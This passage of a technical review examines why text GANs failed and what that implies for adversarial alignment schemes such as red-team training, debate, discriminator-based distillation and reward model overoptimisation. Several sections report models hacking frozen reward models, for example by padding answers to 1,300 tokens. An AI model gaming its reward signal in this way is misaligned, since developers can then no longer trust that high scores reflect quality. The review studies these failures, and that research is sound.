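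Gwern also reports that Tensorfork, a volunteer group that included Gwern, trained BigGAN on about 110 million mixed images without instability. The pictures were poor because of a software bug and because training was far from finished, so the run supports the claim about stability but no claim about quality. Gwern asked other researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed and received none. Brock told Gwern he had stopped working on BigGAN because his interests had changed.

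The next large attempt did run into instability. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, made StyleGAN2, a leading image GAN, 5.7 times as large. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), the image counterpart of the Fréchet distance for sentences, worsened from 29.9 to 34.1. The run processed about 26 million images from a much larger web collection, so memorisation is an unlikely cause. Adding attention layers, the main component of transformers, often made training collapse.

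After thoroughly redesigning the GAN, Kang and colleagues stably trained one with a billion parameters, called GigaGAN. It had a better FID (9.09) than Stable Diffusion (9.62), a diffusion model that took somewhat more computing time to train. GigaGAN also produced a picture in 0.13 seconds, while Stable Diffusion took 2.9. But its pictures were visibly less realistic than those of DALL·E 2, which had a worse FID of 10.39.

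Later work traced some of the fragility to old designs. Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's many special tricks, which worsened its FID on pictures of faces from 7.5 to 12.5. Their paired loss and a modern network then improved it to 7.0. They had not yet tested the resulting model, R3GAN, on large, high-resolution datasets.

Gwern had complained that nobody had measured how GANs improve with computing power. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) did this for four sizes of an image GAN. Larger models often diverged with the smaller models' settings, but lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width fixed this. The FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, then fell steadily, by about 27 percent for each doubling of training compute. The largest model reached 2.18 on ImageNet, compared with 3.43 for the best one-step diffusion-type model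 and 1.35 for slower models that take hundreds of steps.

Gwern was therefore right that image GANs could scale, but size alone did not make them stable. BigGAN needed far more data, GigaGAN needed a new design, and Hyun and colleagues needed a rule for the learning rate.

### What would settle the question for text

All these image generators receive gradients through the picture, so their success shows that a large adversarial game can be stable, but not that a policy gradient can train a large text generator. However, larger batches were the biggest improvement for ScratchGAN and also greatly helped BigGAN, which suggests that more computing power could remove some of the noise. ELECTRA's result suggests otherwise, but it was a side experiment at one scale.

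The missing experiment is to train transformer GANs from scratch at several sizes, alongside maximum likelihood models with the same data and compute, and compare the two using a temperature sweep. If the GANs stayed behind at every size, that would suggest the optimisation is too hard even with more resources. If they caught up but never pulled ahead, they would be unnecessary, as the theorem suggests. Only a GAN that produced better text with the same variety would show that researchers had dropped a better method.

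Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so text GANs were abandoned without a large-scale trial. That is compatible with both other explanations, because researchers had little reason to run such a trial when the method was noisy and an easier method had much the same goal. Since 2025, researchers have tried adversarial training on language models already trained on text by maximum likelihood, which avoids the hardest part of starting from scratch.

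## What should the failure of text GANs lead us to expect from adversarial alignment schemes?

The failure of text GANs gives us good reason to expect stalled learning and narrow behaviour in alignment schemes that set models against each other. It gives us much less reason to think such schemes are unnecessary, because the alternative, maximum likelihood training, needs examples to copy, and often nobody has examples of the behaviour alignment researchers want. Two papers from 2016 describe what GANs share with reinforcement learning, and they help show where the comparison with alignment stops being accurate.

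### GANs as actor-critic methods

An actor-critic method trains a policy network (the actor) together with a value network (the critic), which predicts the reward an action will bring. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, described a task in which such a method becomes a GAN. The actor chooses every pixel of a picture. The environment then randomly shows either that picture or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 for a real picture and 0 for a generated one. The critic has to predict the reward from the picture alone, which is the discriminator's job. The actor must not see which kind of picture the environment has picked, or it could pass on the real one.

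In this task a random draw decides the reward. The average reward is one half whatever the actor does, so the true policy gradient is always zero. But the value estimator learns which features are correlated with the reward, not what causes it. If real pictures have sharp edges, it gives sharp edges a high value, and the actor starts to draw them. Sharp edges then stop predicting the reward, and their value falls. Pfau and Vinyals trace the adversarial behaviour of GANs to this loop. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the actor and the value estimator usually have compatible goals.

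Most alignment schemes differ from GANs on this point because a chatbot that learns to give correct answers has improved, and an accurate scorer would keep rating those answers highly. The GAN loop returns when the scorer relies on signs of a good answer, such as length or a confident tone, that a model can copy without answering well.

### GANs as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and infers the cost function that the expert seems to be minimising. (A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.) Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that one form of it is the same as a GAN with a particular discriminator. This form assumes that the expert produces an output $x$ with probability

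$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-c(x)}$$

where $c(x)$ is the cost and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An ordinary discriminator has to learn its whole score. Here the program supplies the generator's probability $q(x)$, which a language model can compute, and the discriminator learns only $c$ and $Z$:

$$D(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(x)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(x)}+q(x)}$$

The proof has three parts.

1. The $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is the estimate of $Z$ that the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm computes from samples.
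2. With that $Z$, the discriminator's loss has the same gradient as the algorithm's own objective, which is to make the expert's behaviour as probable as possible.
3. The generator's loss is the learned cost minus the entropy of its output, plus a constant.

The third part takes one line if the generator's loss is the sum of the original GAN loss and the alternative one. Since $(1-D)/D=Z\,q(x)\,e^{c(x)}$,

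$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))-\log D(x)]=\log Z+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[c(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log q(x)]$$

and the last term is the entropy with a minus sign.

In the toy language, with $Z=1$, the ideal costs are 0.69 for rain, 1.20 for snow and 1.61 for hail. A generator that minimised cost alone would write only "It is raining", for an average of 0.69, while a perfect generator would average 1.03. Subtracting the entropy protects variety by reversing this order. The perfect generator's loss falls to 0, while the loss of the one that writes only about rain stays at 0.69.

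The ideal costs also stay the same whatever the generator writes, unlike an ordinary discriminator's scores, so a developer could in principle freeze the learned cost function and use it elsewhere.

Developers who penalise a policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_0$ are already adding an entropy term, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=H(\pi)+\sum_x\pi(x)\log\pi_0(x)$$

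Here $H$ is the entropy. If the penalty has weight $\tau$ and the reward model gives output $x$ a reward of $R(x)$, the policy's optimization problem is the same as the generator's in Finn and colleagues' proof, with cost $-R(x)/\tau-\log\pi_0(x)$. The full correspondence is as follows.

| Text GAN | Actor-critic method | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Actor | Policy |
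| Discriminator | Value estimator | Learned cost function |
| Sentence | Action | Trajectory, a whole sequence of actions |
| Real text | Real samples, which bring a reward of 1 | Expert demonstrations |
| Maximum likelihood training | No counterpart | Behavioural cloning |

Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions one by one, and its small mistakes compound, as a language model's may. Finn and colleagues noted that inverse reinforcement learning had succeeded with behaviour that cloning could not learn, and suggested that GANs might likewise help with language even where maximum likelihood training was available. The text GANs of the next three years did not bear this out, though they were not quite a test of the proposal. Finn and colleagues pointed out that SeqGAN did not use the generator's probabilities in its discriminator.

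### How alignment schemes differ from text GANs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a chatbot against a reward model of people's preferences. The table includes it because adversarial reward modelling starts from it.

| Scheme | Who generates | Who scores | Scorer frozen or co-trained | Reference text | Pretrained start | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
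| Text GAN | Generator | Discriminator | Co-trained | Yes | Usually, but small networks | Output that matches real text |
| RLHF | Policy | Reward model | Frozen, or retrained between rounds | No, only comparisons | Yes | Answers that people prefer |
| Adversarial reward modelling | Policy, or a model that looks for the scorer's errors | Reward model | Co-trained | Sometimes, as expert answers | Yes | A policy or reward model that holds up under pressure |
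| Red-team-versus-target training | Attacker writes prompts, target replies | Usually a separate classifier or judge | Usually frozen, while the players may co-train | No | Yes | A target that withstands new attacks |
| Debate | Two debaters | Judge | Either | No, though training questions may have known answers | Yes | A judge who reaches the right answer |

Starting from a capable model removes much of the reward sparsity that hampered text GANs, because the model writes acceptable answers from the outset. It also gives only a few next words a substantial probability at each step, which makes the policy gradient less noisy. The scorer also benefits from starting as a capable model. Wu, Li and Yu suspected that earlier text GANs had done badly because their discriminators gave no reliable guidance, and rebuilt the method around large pretrained models. But a capable starting model helps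 only with behaviour that it already shows occasionally, so an attack that the attacker almost never tries is as hard to learn as the hail sentence was.

The theorem that maximum likelihood training can absorb any successful discriminator requires samples to imitate. Nobody has a representative collection of the prompts that could make a model misbehave, or of correct answers to questions that no expert can answer, so the theorem gives no reason to think red-team training or debate is redundant. It applies, at least in part, where a discriminator learns from expert answers, because a developer could train the policy on those answers directly.

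Some schemes also need only a useful by-product. A GAN has to end with a generator that matches the data, but if an attacker finds 500 real weaknesses and then collapses, developers can still fix the 500. A usable scorer is harder to get as a by-product, because it has to judge cases it has never seen, and GAN training doesn't require that of a discriminator. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* discusses a passage in which BigGAN's developers thought memorisation was consistent with the discriminator's role, which was to guide the generator and not to generalise. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a GAN-like method for copying an expert, discards its discriminator after training. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that the method's inventors were interested only in the policy and did not analyse the reward function it learned. These methods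 therefore give little reason to expect that an adversarially trained reward model would be worth keeping.

### Five expectations

The following expectations are inferences from the mechanics of text GANs, not findings from alignment research.

1. Learning will stall when nearly all samples receive the same verdict. Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 100 attempts and trains on groups of eight, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then 92 percent of the groups contain no success and teach it nothing. At an attack success rate of 50 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups are unanimous. Progress should slow as the rate nears 0 or 100 percent, unless the scorer also grades near misses.
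2. One attacker facing one target will narrow to a few kinds of attack. The number of distinct successful attacks should fall even while the success rate rises. The target may also lose its resistance to older attacks, which developers can check by saving earlier attackers. Training against saved opponents may help, although Pfau and Vinyals tried something similar, a store of old generated samples, and could not get a GAN to match even simple distributions.
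3. A player that nothing holds back will come to dominate. As in text GANs, this should be the player with the easier task. The success rate would then drift towards 0 or 100 percent and learning would stall. One remedy that Pfau and Vinyals list is to freeze the stronger player for a while.
4. A policy will exploit a scorer that stays frozen. The scorer's rating should keep rising after an independent measure of quality has peaked. Text GANs themselves are weak evidence for this, since their discriminators never stayed frozen for long.
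5. A guarantee about a game's equilibrium will not say what training reaches. To find out, developers can freeze the final model and train a new opponent against it. At an equilibrium, the new opponent would do no better than the old one.

### Are mode collapse and overoptimisation the same problem?

Experiments on RLHF had already shown the danger of a frozen scorer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stand in for human judges. Its verdicts trained smaller reward models, and policies then trained against those. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following the curve

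$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. At 2.7 times that distance, the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues call this decline overoptimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the training run itself can look healthy while it happens. A KL penalty did not help the policy reach a higher gold score at a given distance, and worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

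Overoptimisation may be a different failure from the one that afflicted GANs. In an online exchange, one participant warned that a model and its supervisor can go wrong together when both are learning, and gave overoptimisation as an example. A researcher on the study replied that GAN mode collapse seemed largely unrelated, because the study's reward model had learned only from the original policy's output, whereas a GAN's discriminator constantly trains on new samples. Gwern raised a narrower point in the same exchange, doubting that anyone had shown mode collapse to persist in very large GANs.

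The objection is right about the mechanisms. Unlike overoptimisation, mode collapse doesn't require errors in the score, since the toy generator neglects hail even when every score is exact. Sinha and colleagues add that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse without removing it, so developers have to tune its strength carefully. Overoptimisation can also occur without collapse, for example if a policy exploits a preference for long answers by padding them in thousands of different ways. We therefore can't infer much about variety from Gao and colleagues' curves, or much about how soon a policy will exploit a frozen reward model from the mode collapse of text GANs.

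The two problems can still make each other worse once developers retrain the scorer. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where the gold score peaks with a single round, four rounds would give 2.4 times that score. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

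Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth in every set-up, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far helped a lot. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was robust, while policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues also warn that a policy carried over from the previous round may have lost so much entropy that later rounds cannot improve it. Such a policy would also give the next reward model only a few kinds of answers to learn from, so collapse could make retraining the reward model less effective against overoptimisation.

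Retraining the scorer works only if something outside the game corrects it. Real text does this for a discriminator, and new human judgments do it for a retrained reward model. The exchange began with the worry that if a scorer learns mainly from another model's output, the two could drift together towards answers that no person would approve. Another participant expected collapse in such systems to look very different from collapse in GANs, and to depend on how developers divide up the work and how well people can judge one model while another questions it. Debate depends especially on how well people can judge, because it is meant to let them decide questions they could not answer alone.

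## What happens when a discriminator serves as the reward model for a large language model?

A discriminator can improve a large language model if the two train together, but the gains so far are small, and a simpler method without a discriminator has matched them. The main example is *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper that introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). In GAD, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. A discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and its score is the student's reward.

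### A text GAN with a teacher

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each next word, but companies that sell access to a model often return only its text. Developers then usually train the student on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, which brings back exposure bias. GAD lets the student learn from its own answers using only the teacher's text.

For a prompt $x$, write $y_T$ for the teacher's answer and $y_S$ for the student's. The discriminator gives each answer a score $D$, which can be any number, and minimises

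$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher than the student's, the loss is 0.13. If the two answers score the same, it is 0.69. The student is trained to raise $D(x,y_S)$.

1. For one epoch, train the student on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, and train the discriminator to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
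2. Sample eight answers from the student for each prompt.
3. Score them, turn the scores into advantages with GRPO, and update the student.
4. Train the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above each of the eight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more epochs.

SeqGAN also started from maximum likelihood, used a policy gradient, scored only finished text and kept retraining its discriminator. The biggest change is that both networks are now large pretrained models. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs the score. The discriminator compares two answers to the same prompt, much as Huang and colleagues' paired loss compares real and generated pictures. GRPO compares answers within each group of eight, which replaces SeqGAN's Monte Carlo completion, and a KL penalty discourages the student from drifting. The target is also narrower, since the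 student has to match one model's answers to given prompts rather than everything people write.

Ye and colleagues trained students with 3 to 14 billion parameters on about 200,000 chat prompts, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. GPT-4o then rated each student's answers and its own reference answers from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter student.

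| Model | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
| Plain imitation | 50.6 | 319 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 439 |
| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 |

The differences are smaller than they may look. If the reference answer gets an 8, a score of 52.1 means a rating of 8.7, and a score of 51.7 means 8.6. The GAD student's answers were also a third longer than the teacher's, and GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. Ye and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, excluding checkpoints with overlong answers. But human raters did prefer GAD. In almost every test, it won more than half of the comparisons with the original students and with plain imitation, and lost fewer than 30 percent.

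In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta (2026) later trained two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GAD and had three other models judge them. GAD beat plain imitation by 0.1 to 1.9 points with one student and by 1.1 to 2.4 points with the other, depending on the judge. GAD therefore seems to help, but how much is uncertain.

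### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

Ye and colleagues also trained a student by imitation for one epoch, trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two epochs, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward model. After about 300 steps the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With a co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

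A theorem from Ma and colleagues helps to explain the difference. With $p$ for the teacher's distribution and $q$ for the student's, the ideal discriminator under this loss gives the score

$$D^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. An answer scores highly if the teacher gives it more often than the student does. The teacher's answers averaged about 330 tokens, so an ideal discriminator would probably have scored rambling answers of 1,300 tokens very low. The frozen discriminator had trained on a student that wrote answers of ordinary length, and probably had little evidence about such long ones. A co-trained discriminator sees the long answers in its next batch, labelled as the student's, and its score for them falls.

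Even a perfect discriminator would be a bad reward model once frozen, because the reply with the highest reward would be whichever answer the earlier student most underused, as in the toy language.

Co-training may not remove the problem completely. Ye and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking with the co-trained discriminator, but the GAD student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's. An ideal discriminator would have pushed them back towards the teacher's length, so some milder drift seems to have remained.

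### Keeping the two players balanced

GAD depends on warming up both networks. The next table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter student when Ye and colleagues left out one part of the warm-up. The last column averages the results over three sets of prompts unlike the training data.

| Training | Chat prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
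| GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Plain imitation | 49.2 | 48.3 |

Without generator warm-up, the student's answers differ so much from the teacher's that the discriminator separates them easily. This problem, called discriminator overpowering, removes much of GAD's advantage on chat prompts. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up hurts performance more, because an untrained discriminator then supplies the reward for an already trained student. On the other prompts, the student trained this way scored lower than it had before any distillation (48.3).

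Students also scored higher with a discriminator their own size than with a larger one. Doubling the discriminator from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 50.5, and a 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, compared with 48.9 with one its own size. Replacing the paired loss with the older GAN loss, which judges each answer separately, lowered the smaller student's score by one point. These are small differences between single scores, but they agree with results from earlier GANs.

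A separate warm-up may not always be necessary. *TAD* (2026) applies adversarial distillation to robot policies without one. Its student first trains on demonstrations from a different dataset, so the discriminator should easily separate student from teacher at the beginning.

An overpowering discriminator seems less harmful in GAD than it was in text GANs. When Ma and colleagues tested GAD's discriminator on fresh answers throughout a run, it scored the teacher's answer above the student's 89 percent of the time on average. At equilibrium, it would do so only half the time. The student therefore never came close to being indistinguishable from its teacher, but it still improved, because GRPO needs only useful differences among the scores of the student's own answers.

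### Is mode seeking a kinder name for mode collapse?

Ye and colleagues also compared GAD with imitation on a toy problem. The teacher's probabilities over ten outcomes, numbered 0 to 9, formed several humps, but the student's could form only one. Imitation spread the student's probability over all ten outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on the part of the teacher's distribution that the student could reach. Ye and colleagues call GAD's behavior mode seeking and think it makes distillation more effective.

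In this experiment the name is fair. As in Goodfellow's example of two humps, the narrowing comes from the student's limits. The objective also favours it. Using the ideal score as the reward, the policy gradient is

$$\sum_y \nabla q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

so each step reduces the reverse KL divergence. (GRPO's rescaling changes the size of the step for each prompt.) Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the same correspondence for control tasks, along with a different reward formula that corresponds to forward KL. Mode seeking is therefore a consequence of how GAD turns the discriminator's output into a reward, and other choices are possible.

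But a large language model can represent many kinds of answer, and the toy experiment doesn't show whether GAD would keep them. Reverse KL is zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, so a flexible student that drops a mode has failed at its objective, and this failure is mode collapse. The faulty generator of the toy language shows how this can happen. With the ideal score as its reward, "It is hailing" has an advantage of 14.8, compared with 0.70 for "It is snowing". But the generator writes about hail only once in ten million sentences, so the average push towards snow is about 95,000 times as large as the push towards hail.

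The warm-up makes such extreme cases less likely, because imitation gives every common kind of answer a reasonable probability before adversarial training begins. The KL penalty probably adds little protection, since its weight is only 0.001. Ye and colleagues did not report how varied the trained students' answers to a single prompt were, so we don't know whether real models narrow in this way. The temperature sweep that Caccia and colleagues used on text GANs would help to answer this. A chatbot that finds one good answer to each question may lose little from narrowing, but an attacker model that has to find many different weaknesses would lose a lot.

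### Showing the discriminator old answers

Ma and colleagues studied how GAD's discriminator changes as the student does. GAD trains the discriminator only on the student's latest answers. If the student stops making false claims and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator is then trained on refusals but no false claims, and it can stop penalising false claims before the student returns to them. In text GANs, each network adapted to the other's latest behaviour in much the same way. In one run of 748 updates, GAD's discriminator did worse than chance on fresh answers six times, meaning its scores briefly favoured the student's answers over the teacher's.

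Their remedy is to draw half of each discriminator batch from a store of earlier comparisons, while the student still learns only from its own fresh answers. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, while the current student does the reverse. An ideal discriminator trained only on this student would score A 2.77 points above B. If recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time, mixing in those earlier answers lowers the gap to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the reward depends less on the current version of the student.

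With the store, the discriminator fell below chance only once. Students trained this way beat those trained with ordinary GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, and did better on every combination of student, judge and test set. However, the discriminator measurements come from a single run, and the theory assumes that old answers reduce noise by more than the bias they introduce. The store covers only the last 16 steps, so it cannot show the discriminator a mistake from 100 steps earlier.

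Pfau and Vinyals had little success with a similar store in 2016. Ma and colleagues had a much easier problem, because their students were already competent and needed only modest corrections.

### Training without the game

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, removed the discriminator altogether. They asked the student to answer each prompt once, before any training, and paired its answer with the teacher's. After a warm-up by imitation, they trained the student on these fixed pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The loss for a pair is

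$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y_T\mid x)}{q_w(y_T\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y_S\mid x)}{q_w(y_S\mid x)}\right)$$

where $q_w$ is the student after warm-up and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. This is GAD's discriminator loss with the score $D$ replaced by $\beta\log(q/q_w)$, so the student's own probabilities do the discriminator's job. The pairs never change, which means that training needs no sampling, policy gradient or opponent.

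SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27 percent less memory. The quality comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the original paper, where the students sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while SODA's students always chose the most probable next word. The saving in computation is far too large for these differences to matter.

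The source of the rejected answers mattered. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 49.2 when the rejected answers were its own, 48.0 when they came from a different small model, and 47.7 when they were deliberately poor. Replacing the original answers with fresh ones from the student partway through training lowered the score to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when Chen and colleagues did it. They explain that the partly trained student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the student learned less from treating them as bad examples.

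SODA needs a teacher and assumes that the teacher's answer is nearly always better than the student's. Chen and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for students with around 72 billion parameters or more. Where a good teacher exists, SODA supports the view that adversarial training is an inefficient way to learn from examples that a developer could use more directly.

### When all eight answers get the same score

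Another weakness of GAD is that training the discriminator can reduce the score differences among the student's answers, which GRPO learns from. The discriminator is trained only to score the teacher's answer above the student's. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that, for a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 3 and two student answers score 1 and −1, the average loss is 0.073. If both student answers score 0, it is 0.049.

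The ideal discriminator would still rank the student's answers, since its scores depend on how often the teacher gives each one. But a real discriminator may rely on a feature that all eight answers share, such as a phrase the teacher never uses. It can then identify every answer as the student's without learning which is best.

In about 8.5 percent of GAD's groups, the scores varied by less than 15 percent of their usual spread, and GRPO amplifies whatever noise these groups contain. The share of such groups hardly changed over 1,500 steps. In a test with another student, doubling the number of answers per group only reduced the share from 8.0 to 6.8 percent.

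Cui and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the eight sorted scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution around their mean, and they enlarged the bigger differences before GRPO computed the advantages. Fewer than 2 percent of groups then had nearly equal scores, and each of those groups consisted of eight identical answers. With a 3-billion-parameter student and one epoch of adversarial training, the score rose from 48.4 to 50.2.

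After one epoch the penalty alone gave only 47.5, worse than ordinary GAD, but after two epochs it helped (49.6 compared with 48.5). The risk is that the penalty encourages spread even when eight different answers are equally good, a weakness that LeakGAN's rank-based rewards shared. The better results suggest that the enlarged differences usually carried real information, at least for chat answers.

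Neither Cui and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues compared their version of GAD with SODA, so it is unclear whether more stable adversarial training would outperform training without an adversary.

### Learning a reward from expert reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a discriminator on expert reasoning in mathematics, medicine and science, and uses it to reward a language model's own reasoning. The reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, the same log ratio as in GAD. Several features of the training address known faults of older GANs.

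| Technique | Old fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Buffers holding the 50 most recent batches of examples | The discriminator forgets earlier mistakes, and the players chase each other |
| Three discriminator updates for each policy update | The discriminator falls behind and its scores mislead, as in SeqGAN |
| Clipping rewards to a fixed range | The reward grows without limit when $D$ is near 0 or 1, as MaliGAN's weights did near 1 |
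| Counting some of the policy's own solutions as good examples | The discriminator wins by recognising style |

Clipping made little difference. A small model solved between 52 and 58 percent of school mathematics problems across five clipping ranges, and 58 percent without clipping. How the examples were labelled mattered far more. An ordinary discriminator counts every expert solution as good and every generated one as bad. Fanconi and colleagues also counted a generated solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's, and they added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. With another small model on the same kind of problems, accuracy was 31 percent with ordinary labels and 56 percent when generated solutions with matching answers counted as good. The deliberate errors added at most 2 points, but they made the discriminator better at picking out good solutions.

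The trained model beat plain imitation in 7 of 9 combinations of model and subject. The method checks whether two final answers agree, which is much of what a verifier does, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as needing no external verifier. The model did better in all nine cases when they used a verifier's verdict on the final answer directly as the reward, so the game was not the best way to train it when the answers could be checked.

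Learning the reward also produces a discriminator that is useful after training. Choosing the solution it scored highest out of 16 was better than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. Discriminators trained on one subject also helped choose solutions in another. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted an error into a correct solution, the score fell most sharply within seven tokens of the error in up to 86 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent by chance. BigGAN's discriminator gave little reason to expect these results. The difference is probably that the labels here depended on whether the solution was correct as well as on who wrote it.

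Co-training did not always prevent reward hacking. In some runs, the learned reward rose while accuracy on new problems did not. This happened most often when the discriminator scored every token.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also learns from expert answers without a task-specific verifier, but it trains both the policy and the discriminator to reason before they answer or judge. This should make it harder for the discriminator to rely on superficial signs, though it makes every reward slower to compute.

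### One score for a long answer

GAD's students write answers of several hundred tokens and get one score for each, whereas SeqGAN struggled to assign credit within 20 words. GAD does not solve this problem, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A good sentence in a bad answer becomes less likely along with the rest. Training can still work because the student already writes well and each answer is compared with seven others to the same prompt. Over many prompts, the effects on words that merely happened to appear in good or bad answers tend to cancel out.

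Scoring more often can reduce performance. Fanconi and colleagues compared scoring once at the end, every 15 tokens, and at every token. The single score was best in 7 of 9 cases. On school mathematics, one model solved 86 percent of problems with a single score, 79 percent with scores every 15 tokens, and only 38 percent with scores at every token. They attribute this to errors in the token scores. The experiment does not test credit assignment fully, because all three versions averaged their scores into one advantage for the whole solution.

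In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary frozen reward model to give different parts of an answer different credit. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how much the total score changes, and uses the changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. An AI judge preferred the result to standard RLHF in 53 percent of comparisons and preferred standard RLHF in 36.5 percent. Dividing the score directly among tokens, without the sentence step, was less stable early in training, especially at high learning rates. Their explanation is that people judge claims and sentences, so a preference gives little information about any single token.

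ScratchGAN needed a reward for every word. Its generator had not learned any grammar before training began, so a score for each word gave it useful feedback from the start. A pretrained model can already predict which words fit, and it usually has to learn a property of a whole sentence or argument.

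## Does training a reward model on its own errors make it harder to exploit?

Retraining a reward model on answers that fooled it makes it harder to exploit. In one experiment, policies could train two to three times as long before their answers got worse. But retraining mainly protects against the kinds of error the adversary finds. It also requires developers to have some independent way to tell which high-scoring answers are bad.

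### Two kinds of error in a frozen reward model

Gao and colleagues considered two main reasons why the gold score, their stand-in for human judgment, eventually fell while the frozen reward model's score kept rising.

One is noise. Suppose the reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. A policy that seeks high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both vary normally, the share of any gain in score that reflects quality is

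$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, the gold score rises half as much as the reward model's score. It never falls, so noise of this kind cannot explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers, for example, keeps rewarding extra length after it stops helping. In their curve, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, they link noise to $\alpha$ and unfamiliar answers to $\beta$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. If $\alpha$ were 1, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79, and the policy could move to a distance of 4.5 instead of 2.7 before the score started to fall.

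More training data helped too, though reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should let a policy move, given the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy mattered less, since a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. They warned, however, that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for policies that could.

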